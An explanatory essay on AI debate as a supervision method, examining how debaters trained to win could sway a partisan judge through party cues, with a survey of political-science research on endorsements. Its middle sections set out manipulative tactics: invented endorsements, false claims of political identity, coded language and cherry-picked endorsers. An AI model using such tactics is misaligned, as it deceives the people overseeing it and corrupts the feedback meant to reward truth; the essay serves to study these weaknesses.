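# Party cues and shared identity as ways for AI debaters to win over a judge

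## How AI debate works and what counts as a party cue

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems. Two systems, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, who can be a person or another AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method to get around a limit of a common way to train AI systems, in which people rate a system's answers and developers train the system to earn high ratings. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When a task is too hard for them, they start to reward answers that merely look good. Debate adds a second system that gains by pointing out what the rater missed.

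Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with an answer key, such as programming problems or questions about a short story. Questions about politics and values have no answer key. People who judge a debate about taxes or immigration also have loyalties, and training may teach a debater to appeal to those loyalties instead of arguing the merits. The debater might tell the judge which party backs its side, or write like someone from the judge's camp.

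### From the question to the reward

In the original game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following a plain-language instruction such as to choose the debater who said "the most useful true thing". One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

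The verdict is the training reward. A model plays the game against a copy of itself many times, much as Go programs learned Go, and training makes the kinds of statements that won more likely in the next game. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, because training has favoured answers that survive attack. Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and score most of the games. That model would also learn any regular weakness in the human verdicts, and the debaters would encounter it repeatedly.

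In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. Later experiments vary the format. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) assigned two debaters fixed sides on a claim about COVID-19. The judges were people with strong prior beliefs about the pandemic. In each of three rounds, debater A spoke first, then debater B, then the judge, who could question either debater. A yes-or-no policy debate usually looks more like the COVID-19 version, with each system arguing its assigned side even if it would have answered differently on its own.

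The case for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller had not thought of either fact but can understand both. A debater with a bad answer has to defend all of it, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If that holds generally, the best way to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

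The paper supports this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. In the analogy, the judge is a fast procedure *H* that answers yes or no to a question *q*. Alone, the judge can settle only what it can compute directly, *H(q)*. With one adviser supplying evidence *x*, it can settle whether any evidence would make it say yes, written ∃x *H(q, x)*. With an opponent who replies with *y*, it can settle whether any argument survives every possible reply, written ∃x ∀y *H(q, x, y)*. If the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can bring a fast judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

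In the theorem, *H* is chosen after the problem is given, to suit that problem, but a human judge's *H* isn't chosen this way. If a judge leans towards whatever her party supports, perfect debaters will still find the statements most likely to win her over, but the theorem gives no reason to expect those statements to be true.

Irving and colleagues raise a version of this worry. People show belief bias, a tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. A debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge believes may be very hard to beat, and strong debaters would probably learn to use the bias in one direction or the other. The suggested remedies include better instructions, extra weight for better judges, and a majority vote among several judges. A vote cancels errors that differ from one judge to the next, but it does little about a loyalty that most of the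 panel shares.

### Why the hope weakens without an answer to check

A debate has to end in something the judge can check. The 2018 paper gives the example of a coin flip, where arguing over heads or tails is useless if nobody shows the judge the coin. In the paper's one experiment, the judge could check pixels. Two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed, one per turn. The debaters could not fake a pixel, but they could choose pixels to mislead. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest and a lying debater each committed to a digit and then chose the six pixels between them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

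The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. A liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a rule that debaters could reveal only the bright pixels of the pen stroke, so the honest debater couldn't show the dark gap that would have ruled out an 8. The judge could therefore get the digit wrong even though every pixel shown was genuine.

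A policy debate involves some checkable facts, such as what a bill requires or how long a safety test takes, but no single fact settles it. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about how much delay a gain in safety is worth. The 2018 paper acknowledges that a reader might trust debate to tell a cat from a dog but doubt it on complex moral questions, where a judge may stick with a mistaken first reaction. Factual debates can fail too. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the "obfuscated arguments" problem, identified by Barnes and Christiano in 2020, in which the debater on the wrong side builds an argument so long and tangled that the other cannot answer it simply.

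Debate therefore depends heavily on the judge. Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers should study human judgment by experiment, as seriously as they study the machines. In their view, debate amplifies the judge's tendencies. If a biased judge is willing to adjust, an honest debater can help by exposing the bias. But if the judge welcomes statements that flatter the bias, debaters will supply more of them, and the most successful debater may be quite malicious. They suspect that a threshold of judging ability separates the two outcomes, but admit that this is only an intuition and say that nobody knows which side of it people are on. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues later outlined, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, but they still had to assume that human input rewards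 correct answers reliably enough.

Irving and Askell count in-group bias among the weaknesses that matter. In their political example, a system might learn to express policy arguments in "coded racial language" because it sounds more convincing. The system could do this without intending to deceive. If its only training signal is which answers people prefer, it may have no separate notion of truth.

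Irving and Askell also explain why the problem is hard to measure. Developers want debate for questions where no other source of truth exists, so nobody can check the judge's verdict. They advise starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not, then moving towards questions of value. One of their proposals partly avoids the difficulty by building on an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent out about 5,000 résumés, identical except for names that sounded white or African American. The name changed how often employers replied. Nobody knows which applicant deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name should not decide it. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to see whether open argument about the candidate would reduce the discrimination.

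Researchers can test a party label with the same design by keeping the arguments fixed, swapping the party, and checking whether the verdict changes. The result is harder to interpret than in the résumé study because a party's endorsement, unlike a name on a résumé, can be reasonable evidence about what is being judged.

### Party cues, groups and arguments

A party cue is information about which party, or which of its leaders, supports or opposes a position. Policy content is the rest of what a judge might consider, namely what the proposal would do and the arguments and evidence about it. The word "cue" comes from research on mental shortcuts. *How Voters Form Left-Right Images of Parties* defines a heuristic as a rule that turns a set of cues into a belief with less effort than the alternatives require. Political scientists have long theorized that people use party cues this way. Tappin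 and McKay (2026) explain in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* that the theory predicts a cue's influence depends on how much people know about the policy, how hard they think, or both.

Party cues are more than shortcuts, because a party is also a group that people belong to. A person's in-group is the group they identify with, and the out-group is its rival. For a committed Republican in the United States, the political out-group is usually the Democrats, and vice versa. An identity appeal is any move that invites the judge to agree because the speaker or the position belongs to the judge's in-group, or to reject a position because the out-group holds it.

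These moves push a judge away from asking whether the reasons hold up and towards judging by the source, meaning who is speaking or who else agrees. Judging by the source can stop a debate from helping even when the topic isn't political. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), AI judges labelled answers to coding and logic problems as right or wrong after a second model had criticised them. Debate helped when the judge treated the criticism as a claim to verify. In the pairings where debate brought no gain, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken and took the criticism as testimony. The study leaves open whether the same holds where no program can check the answer. A judge of a political question has less to verify, and a familiar party name gives the judge an easy reason not to check.

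### Five ways to bring identity into a debate

A debate on whether developers of advanced AI should need a licence offers plenty of policy content to argue over. A September 2023 framework from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal, put forward by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern their data and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit them. One debater can argue that testing before release catches dangers while they are still easy to fix. The other can argue that licences slow useful work, or that large companies will end up steering the regulator, a risk the framework tries to limit with conflict-of-interest rules. In this example, the judge is a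 Republican voter, and both debaters know it.

The debater in favour could cite a real endorsement. Hawley proposed licensing in 2023. In 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep advanced models off the market until they meet safety criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). In September 2026 the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). For a Democratic judge, the debater could mention Blumenthal and leave Hawley out, which would also be true. If the debater misleads at all, it is by choosing the name to suit the judge.

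Real endorsements also fit a proposal more or less closely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez back a bill that would in effect create permits for work on "advanced" AI, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, goes much further than a licence: it would ban superintelligent systems outright and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place. A debater who offers Sanders as a supporter of licensing has a real name and has left out most of what he wants. (Calling him a Democrat would be a plain error, as he sits as an independent.)

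An invented endorsement is a simple lie. A debater might tell the judge that the Republican party in the judge's state has put AI licensing in its platform when it hasn't. Debate should work best against this kind of cue, since the opponent can deny the claim and the judge can look it up. But a judge who has only the transcript can't check the claim and is left with one debater's word against the other's.

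The debater could instead claim an identity: "As a lifelong conservative I distrust regulators, and I still want this licence." The sentence also draws on the trust that people may give an unlikely messenger, a speaker who argues against the position expected of their group. The claim is false, because a language model has not lived as a conservative and cannot vote. An opponent may have to use a turn to expose this, and doing so shows nothing about licences, because the falsehood is about the speaker. Softer wording, such as "those of us who value limited government", makes a similar claim that is harder to prove false.

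Coded language signals a political identity to some readers without stating one. For the Republican judge, the debater might say that a licence would stop Silicon Valley elites from experimenting on American families. For a Democratic judge, it might say that the same safety test would make corporations answer to working people. Neither sentence names a party. The opponent can contest the loaded description but has no endorsement or claim of membership to refute, and complaining about the word "elites" may puzzle a judge who didn't consciously notice the signal.

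The debater against the licence can tie the other side to the out-group by telling the Republican judge that permits for AI are a project of Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. This describes the bill that Wilkins covers accurately enough, but it leaves out Hawley. The obvious reply is to name him, which is fair. Both debaters have then named politicians, but the judge still hasn't heard whether testing before release would work. A dishonest debater could also attribute to the out-group a plan it never made.

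Inventing an endorsement and claiming a political identity both involve a falsehood. Citing a real endorsement does not, while using coded language or tying the opponent to the out-group may or may not involve one. The central claim of debate, that lies are harder to defend than to expose, therefore applies to only some of these moves. Irving and colleagues also want judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater reveals it. This could apply to citing real endorsements selectively, if the judge considers it misleading to leave out supporters from the other party.

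## When it is reasonable to follow an endorsement

A true endorsement can be good evidence. Few people who vote on a complicated measure read it, but a voter who hears that a group she trusts supports it learns something about what it would do. Political scientists studying voters and campaigns have worked out when this reasoning is sound. A judge who hears that a Republican senator backs AI licensing faces much the same problem, except that a debater chose which senator to mention.

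### The case for shortcuts

Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that learning about politics often takes a citizen more effort than it is worth, and Boudreau (2016), in *The Persuasion Effects of Political Endorsements*, finds that later models of endorsements rest on this idea. So a busy citizen does well to follow a source she trusts if that source has already studied the question.

Popkin (1991), in the chapter *Acquiring Data*, notes that a college senior who spends a week choosing a law school will make a better choice of school, while one who spends it studying trade deficits will only cast a better-informed vote. So people pick up most of their political information while doing other things, such as learning about interest rates when buying a home or about inflation when shopping. When they have no other information, they assume their party will take the position they favour, much as an investor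 projects a company's earnings from its record.

Voters don't accept everything their party tells them. In 1940 Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term, and the Democrats argued against "changing horses" in midstream. Researchers who interviewed voters that year found hardly any Democrats who tried to justify a third term in itself. Popkin also reports, from a study of a later campaign, that voters judged the candidates' positions more accurately on issues the candidates fought over. This is encouraging for AI debate, where debaters take opposing sides on every issue.

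Defenders of shortcuts accept that voters know little. Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, quoted by Newswise (1998), argued that a reasoned choice "requires the ability to predict the consequences of actions", not full information. Voters can get that prediction from an endorsement.

California provided a test in November 1988, when voters faced five competing measures on insurance. Insurers sponsored three, trial lawyers sponsored one, and consumer campaigners allied with Ralph Nader sponsored Proposition 103. Some of the insurers' measures had names that sounded friendly to consumers, such as "No Fault Automobile Insurance". Consumer Watchdog's *Insurance Reform in California*, which comes from the campaigners' side, reports that insurers spent over $60 million trying to defeat Proposition 103, while the campaign for it spent $2.9 million. Proposition 103 was the only one of the five to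 pass, with 51% of the vote.

In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed voters leaving the polls. Almost all of them bought car insurance, so he could reasonably assume they wanted lower premiums or better compensation after an accident. He asked what they knew about the content of the ballot measures and, separately, whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each. Voters who knew little about the content but did know the industry's position voted almost exactly like the well-informed, differing by less than three percentage points on every measure. Voters who knew neither differed from the well-informed by about 8 points on Proposition 101 and 49 points on Proposition 103.

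The match is probably overstated. The knowledge score gave credit for leaving wrong options blank as well as for ticking right ones, so some of the "well-informed" may have been guessing. People who had noticed the industry's position may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, scoring alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 49 points.

The cue in this case was mostly a warning. Voters saw that the insurers' interests conflicted with their own and voted against what the insurers wanted. The cue did not depend on party loyalty either. The measures belonged to neither party, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*, 60% of Republicans had a favourable view of Nader, who often opposed big business.

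### What the judge has to believe about the speaker

Lupia and McCubbins turned this into a general model in a 1998 book, and Lupia (2004), in *The Democratic Dilemma*, set out its steps in slides. A listener must choose between *x* and *y*. A speaker, who may lie, tells her that *x* is better or worse than *y*. The listener assigns probabilities to whether *x* is better for her (*b*), whether the speaker shares her interests (*c*), and whether the speaker knows which option is better (*k*).

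If she is going to act on what she hears, a knowledgeable speaker who shares her interests will tell the truth and one with opposed interests will lie. She should therefore believe the speaker only if *c* is greater than one half and *k* is greater than zero. These are minimum requirements, and the full conditions also depend on *b* and on how much she stands to gain or lose. In the simplest case, she initially gives *x* a 50% chance of being better, and the speaker is certain to know the answer. If the speaker then says *x* is better, the probability that it is equals *c*, so she learns nothing when *c* = 0.5.

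Outside forces can make up for a lack of shared interests. The model includes three: a chance that the truth comes out whatever the speaker says, a penalty for lying, and a visible cost of speaking at all. Lupia and McCubbins tested the model with coin tosses. One person earned a dollar for each correct prediction of a toss she couldn't see, and an adviser told her heads or tails. The experimenters paid some advisers when she was right and others when she was wrong, and used hidden die rolls to keep her uncertain about the adviser's interests and knowledge. In some trials they added a penalty for lying or a check on what the adviser said. According to Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, these experiments supported the theory.

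An AI debater easily meets the condition on knowledge, because a current language model is likely to know more than most judges about a licensing bill and who supports it.

Shared interests are hard to establish in debate. If a coin toss decides which side a debater argues, the chance that a win for the debater is also the right verdict for the judge is exactly one half before anyone speaks. Under the model, the judge should ignore the speaker at that probability. In any case, the debater will recommend its side whether that side is right or wrong, so the recommendation alone carries no information. When debaters may choose their own answers, as in the original 2018 game, their interests match the judge's only to the extent that true answers win. Debate is supposed to bring that about, and it cannot be assumed here.

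So the judge has to rely on the outside forces, and debate provides some. One penalty is that a debater caught inventing an endorsement may lose the round. But checks and penalties don't stop a debater from citing a true endorsement, such as Josh Hawley's, even if every other Republican the debater looked up is against licensing.

The effort behind a statement gives a judge even less reason to trust a debater. An industry that spends millions on a ballot campaign shows that it has a lot at stake, but a debater can add another sentence with almost no effort. A limit on turns makes each one more valuable, but equally so for honest and dishonest debaters.

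An endorsement reported in a debate also has two speakers, the politician and the debater. The judge needs to ask whether Hawley understands AI and shares her goals, and whether she can trust the debater's choice of Hawley. A voter who hears a senator speak on the news has less reason to worry about the second question.

In the model, the *c* and *k* a listener perceives determine whether she is persuaded, but the quality of her choice depends on their real values. In a telephone experiment, interviewers asked 1,464 people whether spending money on more prisons was a good idea. Most respondents first heard that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed it. Lupia found that a host's influence came from how knowledgeable respondents thought he was and how much they thought he agreed with them, and that shared ideology mattered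 only through these perceptions. A debater that writes "as a lifelong conservative" raises the *c* a conservative judge perceives without changing the real *c*, so she becomes easier to persuade but no better at choosing. Lupia (1991), in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, had already shown that without credible cues, rational voters can pick the option that leaves them worst off, which gives well-funded interests room to manipulate election results.

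### Advice that goes against the adviser's bias

In 1985 Randall Calvert published a model of a decision maker who takes imperfect advice. Its main result was that a biased adviser can be more useful than an unbiased one. An example with made-up numbers shows why.

A judge is 80% sure that a licensing bill is good. She can consult a neutral adviser, who endorses 75% of good bills and 25% of bad ones. Consulting him cannot change what she does, because even if he rejects the bill, her confidence only falls to 57%, and she still supports it. She could instead ask an adviser who favors regulation and endorses 95% of good bills and 60% of bad ones. She would learn little from his endorsement, since he endorses most such bills. But if he rejects this one, her confidence falls to 33%, and she changes her mind.

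Calvert concludes that it can be rational to listen to sources that share one's leaning, though this habit usually looks like prejudice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the point to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from an adviser with a known bias can alert a leader to a danger that a neutral adviser would not reveal. The argument holds only if the listener knows which way the adviser leans.

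A debater with an assigned side is the extreme case of bias. It always recommends that side, so it never makes a surprising recommendation, and the closest it can come is a concession. If a debater arguing for licences admits that licences would slow small companies down, the judge has good reason to believe the admission, because it hurts the debater's case.

The surprise can instead come from the people a debater cites. A Republican judge who expects her party to dislike regulation should find Hawley's support for licensing more informative than Richard Blumenthal's. A debater trained to win has a strong incentive to find someone like Hawley to cite, or to pose as such a person. Posing this way imitates the useful advice Calvert describes but misleads the judge about which way the speaker leans. Experiments discussed later test how strongly people respond to genuine unlikely messengers.

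### When the messenger replaces the message

In the models, people use an endorsement to work out what a policy would do, but critics doubt that people actually use endorsements this way. Scholars had praised reliance on political leaders as rational and effective, and Kuklinski and Hurley (1994) responded in *On Hearing and Interpreting Political Messages* with what they called a cautionary tale. In their survey experiment, white and African-American respondents read a statement that Black Americans should rely more on themselves, and the experimenters varied which politician they credited with it. Black respondents were more likely to agree when the statement was credited to Jesse Jackson or Clarence Thomas, both Black, than when it was credited to George Bush or Ted Kennedy, both white.

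Jackson was a liberal Democrat and Thomas a conservative judge, so someone using the name to infer the policy behind the words should have drawn quite different conclusions from the two. Their shared membership of the respondents' in-group seems to have been enough to win agreement. Following the name could still be reasonable, because "Rely on yourselves" may mean something different coming from a member of the community than from an outsider, and race may be a fair guide to whose interests the speaker has at heart. But the same argument can be made for any in-group, and a debater can exploit it.

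A second objection concerns how to judge whether a shortcut works. Lupia checked whether poorly informed voters behaved like well-informed ones. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, checked whether the well-informed were getting what they wanted. They surveyed 1,002 people leaving polling places in San Diego in November 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to generate half their energy from renewable sources by 2025. They asked people how they had voted, what they knew, and whether they wanted much more renewable energy even at a higher price.

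Voters who knew that the utilities opposed the measure again voted like those who knew the basic facts. But neither group was more likely than uninformed voters to vote in line with their stated preferences. This is some evidence against the theory, which McCubbins helped to develop before co-writing this study. However, most voters in every group did vote in line with their preferences, which left little for knowledge to improve. Burnett and colleagues also acknowledge that a supporter of renewable energy might have voted no because the measure was badly designed.

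In *The Political Environment and Citizen Competence*, Kuklinski (2001) reports other critics' view that American politics gives voters considerably less help than advocates of shortcuts suppose. Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk (2008) suspect that shortcuts work less well in politics than in many other areas of life. If a judge's party is a poor guide to her interests, even an honest report of its position can mislead her.

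### An endorsement met by chance and one picked to win

Suppose a judge thinks a licensing bill is as likely to be good as bad, where "good" means she would support it if she understood it fully. Her party is a decent guide, endorsing 75% of good bills and 25% of bad ones. She happens to see in the news that it has endorsed this one. Out of 100 good bills and 100 bad ones, the party would endorse 75 good bills and 25 bad ones, so three quarters of the bills it endorses are good. Her estimate should rise from 50% to 75%.

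Now she hears of an endorsement from the debater arguing for the bill. The debater can look through ten party figures who make up their minds independently, each with the same record as the party, and it needs only one supporter. If the bill is bad, each figure turns it down with probability 0.75, and all ten do so with probability 0.75¹⁰, which is about 0.056. The debater therefore finds a supporter 94% of the time. If the bill is good, the chance of finding nobody is 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million. A supporter turns up almost regardless of whether the bill is any good, and the judge's estimate should be

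1 / (1 + 0.944) ≈ 0.51.

The same endorsement should raise a judge's confidence in a bill by 25 percentage points if she came across it by chance, but by only about one point if someone who wants to win picked it. A judge who overlooks this difference will still raise her confidence to 75%, and will do so for 94 out of every 100 bad bills, even though nobody has lied to her.

The size of the discount depends on how much choice the debater had. With three figures to search instead of ten, the judge's estimate should be 63%. An endorsement that she could have named in advance, such as that of the party's leader, keeps most of its value because there is only one leader. If the debater can pick among the leader, the platform and a former president, it again has several sources to search. The discount also depends on how independent the figures are. If all ten copied the leader, searching would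 gain the debater nothing and her estimate should be the full 75%. Real parties fall between full independence and copying, but a debater can usually search far more than ten people.

An opponent who can search the same ten figures changes the picture. Suppose first that each debater may name one person.

| What the judge learns | Chance of this if the bill is good | Chance of this if it is bad | Her estimate afterwards |
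|---|---|---|---|
| She happens to see the party's endorsement | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| One debater searches ten figures and names a supporter | over 99.9% | 94% | 51% |
| Both debaters search; one names a supporter, the other an opponent | 94% | 94% | 50% |
| Both debaters search; only the supporter's side finds anyone | 5.6% | about 0.0001% | over 99.9% |

In most debates the two names cancel out and the judge returns to her original estimate, which is better than a false 75%. In a few, the opponent finds nobody to name. She learns a great deal from that, but only if she knows that the opponent searched and would have named someone if it could. Otherwise, she can't distinguish an opponent that found nobody from one that preferred to use its turn on the safety tests.

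The judge learns most if the debaters together report all ten positions. Each supporter then multiplies the odds that the bill is good by three, and each opponent divides them by three, so a split of eight to two leaves odds of 729 to 1 in favour. A judge who followed the majority would be right about 92% of the time, face a tie 6% of the time and be wrong 2% of the time. The selection problem disappears because neither debater can hide the names that hurt its side. These figures again assume that the ten opinions are independent. If the ten follow one another, the tally is much weaker evidence.

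Suspicion of an endorsement may also be reasonable. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes a model of rational choice in which negative information about a candidate can strengthen a voter's good opinion of him. A debate judge could reason in a similar way. If a debater uses one of its few turns to tell her that Bernie Sanders supports permits, she may wonder whether it had a better argument against testing, and lower her opinion of its case.

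## Experiments that vary party endorsement and policy content

Models of endorsement describe how a sensible listener would respond to a party's position, while survey experiments measure how people actually respond. Researchers typically describe a policy, tell a random part of the sample which party supports it, and compare the two groups' opinions. Tappin and Hewitt (2021), in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, write that perhaps hundreds of such experiments have shown that party cues influence policy opinions.

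That much is settled, but people who cite these experiments often run together three claims:

- Cues move opinion: people like a policy more when they hear that their party supports it.
- Cues outweigh content: the party's position changes opinion more than the details of the policy or the arguments about it.
- Cues block content: someone who knows her party's position responds less to the arguments than she otherwise would.

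If party cues only shift a judge's opinion, an endorsement gives an AI debater an advantage that better arguments can overcome. If cues outweigh policy content, the debater with better arguments will often lose. If cues stop the judge from responding to policy content, more rounds of argument won't help.

A simple equation separates the claims. Suppose a voter rates a policy from 1 to 7. Let *C* be 1 if she has seen that her party's leader supports it and 0 if she hasn't, and let *M* be 1 if she has read an argument against it. Then

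rating = *a* + *bC* + *mM* + *dCM*.

Cues move opinion if *b* is above zero. They outweigh content if *b* is larger than the size of *m*, which is negative here because the argument lowers the rating. They block content if *d* is positive, because *d* then cancels some of *m* when she has seen both the cue and the argument. With made-up numbers, she might rate the policy 5.0 with neither, 5.4 with the cue alone and 4.7 with the argument alone. If she sees both and gives the argument its usual weight, her rating is 5.1. If the cue blocks the argument completely, her rating is 5.4. The cue outweighs the argument in both cases, so we can't conclude that cues block content from evidence that they outweigh it.

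### Cohen's two welfare plans

The best-known evidence that party endorsement outweighs policy content comes from psychologist Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003). Cohen selected strongly liberal and strongly conservative students with firm views on welfare, told them the study was about memory, and gave them two newspaper reports to read. He had made up the second report, which described a state welfare plan.

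In the generous version, a family with one child received almost $800 a month, plus $200 for each additional child. It also got full medical insurance, food stamps, help with housing and day care, job training and two years of college tuition. Benefits lasted eight years, after which the family was guaranteed a job. The harsh version paid $250 a month, plus $50 for each additional child, with partial medical insurance, a lifetime limit of 18 months and none of the other help. No real programme at the time was more generous than the first or harsher than the second.

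Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan. The other half read the reverse. All the students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Plan and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous plan, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh plan, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
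| Generous plan, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh plan, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals rated the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives averaged 5.49 for plans their party backed and 2.69 for plans it opposed. Averaged over the party conditions, both groups preferred the generous plan by similar amounts, 0.36 points for liberals and 0.33 for conservatives. Cohen concluded that the party's position had eliminated the persuasive effect of the content.

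The students had read the content, though. Most remembered the payments and time limits accurately, and Cohen dropped the few who were far off. Each party also persuaded more when it backed the plan that people would not expect from it, which Cohen had not predicted. With Republican support, the two groups of students together rated the generous plan 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. With Democratic support, they rated the generous plan 3.88 and the harsh one 4.59, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Cohen suggests that people may prefer moderates, may examine a surprising message more closely, or may trust a source that speaks against its known bias. The last explanation is close to Calvert's argument about biased advisers, and experiments that vary the messenger test it more directly.

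The surprise effect shows that content did affect students' preferences, but in opposite directions that averaged out to near zero. When the other party backed the plan, liberals preferred the generous version by 1.20 points and conservatives preferred the harsh one by 0.62, as their ideology would predict. When their own party backed it, the preferences flipped, and conservatives preferred the generous version by 1.27. With about nine students in each cell, the smaller gaps could easily be chance, but students who ignored the plan could not have produced the larger ones.

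Two further experiments added groups who were told nothing about the parties' positions. In Study 2, liberals in this group preferred the generous plan to the harsh one, 4.75 to 3.31. Other liberals read either that Republicans backed the generous plan or that Democrats backed the harsh one, and they preferred the harsh plan, 5.00 to 3.20. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as much as other students did. In Study 3, conservatives saw both plans side by side. They preferred the harsh plan when they were told nothing about the parties' positions, but preferred the generous plan when they were told that Republicans supported it.

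### What the cue did to the meaning of a policy

When Cohen asked the students in Study 1 what had shaped their opinion, they rated the views of the typical Democrat or Republican lowest, at 3.25 out of 7. They rated the plan's details at 5.71 and their own philosophy of government at 5.88. Students who had seen the party's position did not rate the party's influence significantly higher than students who hadn't.

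Cohen calls this blindness, which may be slightly too strong. In all four experiments that made the comparison, students who had seen the cue rated the party's influence about half a point higher than those who had not. With samples this small, none of the differences was significant by itself, but the consistent gap suggests that some students were faintly aware of the party's influence on them. Students thought the party influenced others much more. In Study 4, liberal students rated the influence of party lawmakers at 3.43 for themselves, 5.24 for other Democrats at their school and 5.61 for Republicans.

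Study 4 also looked at how the cue worked. Forty-nine liberal students read about a government programme that offered people on welfare job training and work. The average rating was 4.97 among students who were told nothing about the parties' positions and 3.67 among those who read that Democrats opposed the programme. Cohen then asked the students to write an editorial about it for a policy institute, which they believed would pass their views on to decision makers. In the group without the cue, 76% wrote in favour, while 71% of those who saw the cue wrote against.

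Liberals who heard nothing about the parties described the programme as training that would help poor people find jobs and support themselves. Many who knew that Democrats opposed it described a scheme that pushed people into menial labour. Independent coders, who did not know which students had seen the cue, found that 54% of editorials in the opposition group described a mostly harsh programme, against 16% in the other group. The opposition group also put less weight on personal responsibility and more on direct relief for the poor. When Cohen adjusted statistically for how liberal and how generous students thought the programme was, and for which values they stressed, the effect of the cue disappeared. But this adjustment cannot show whether students came to see the programme differently and then opposed it, or decided to oppose it first and found reasons afterwards.

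The students took in the policy's content but gave it a different meaning when they saw the party cue, so quick guessing in place of reading would not explain these results. In Study 3, students rated their own care in reading at about 6 out of 7 whether or not they had seen the cue. In both experiments, the cue made no difference to how many thoughts they listed or how many details they recalled.

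Stronger arguments did not reduce the cue's effect on students much either. Half the students in Study 4 read a version that argued from economic and ethical principles, and half read one that cited scientific evidence that the programme worked. The party's opposition made the vaguer arguments from principle seem weak. Students judged the evidence equally strong with or without the cue, yet the cue lowered their support about as much as it did for students who read the other version. This gives some support to the claim that cues block content, although an experiment with around a dozen students in each cell could detect only a very large difference.

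The samples are the main weakness of all four studies. The 72 students kept in Study 1 came mostly from an introductory psychology course, and Cohen had chosen them for their strong partisanship. Depending on the term, 7% to 38% of the students he screened qualified as liberals and 4% to 17% as conservatives. Cohen notes that undergraduates may be easier to sway than older adults, or may have weaker party loyalty. He also always presented both parties' positions together, so liberals may have been moving away from Republicans more than towards Democrats.

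In the first two experiments, the articles included arguments as well as the party cue. When Republicans supported the plan, the article quoted one who said it gave sufficient coverage without undermining the work ethic, which gave conservatives a way to interpret a generous programme. Cohen ran a small follow-up with 29 liberals that kept the percentages but left out the quotations. Democratic opposition lowered the rating of the generous plan from 5.20 to 4.07, a drop of 1.13 points, compared with 1.55 in Study 2, which included quotations. Most of the effect therefore remained without the quotations, as far as two such small experiments can show.

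### Experiments that gave people more to read

Later experiments tested party cues against policy content more directly. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) reports two experiments in which people learned about a policy in some detail. In one, they read a news-style article about changes to Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Bullock varied both the direction of the changes and the parties' positions on them. The policy affected people's attitudes at least as much as the parties' positions did, and the party cues did not make people think less about the policy. These results count against the claims that cues outweigh content and that they stop people from considering it. Bullock adds that people outside experiments rarely have even a little information about a policy, so cues can influence them more.

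Boudreau and MacKenzie (2014) came to a similar conclusion in *Informing the Electorate?*, using real ballot initiatives in California. They gave some voters the parties' positions, others information about what the measure would do, and others both. People moved away from their own party's position when the information gave them a compelling reason to. A ballot initiative resembles the question put to a debate judge because the voter votes yes or no on a particular proposal rather than choosing a party.

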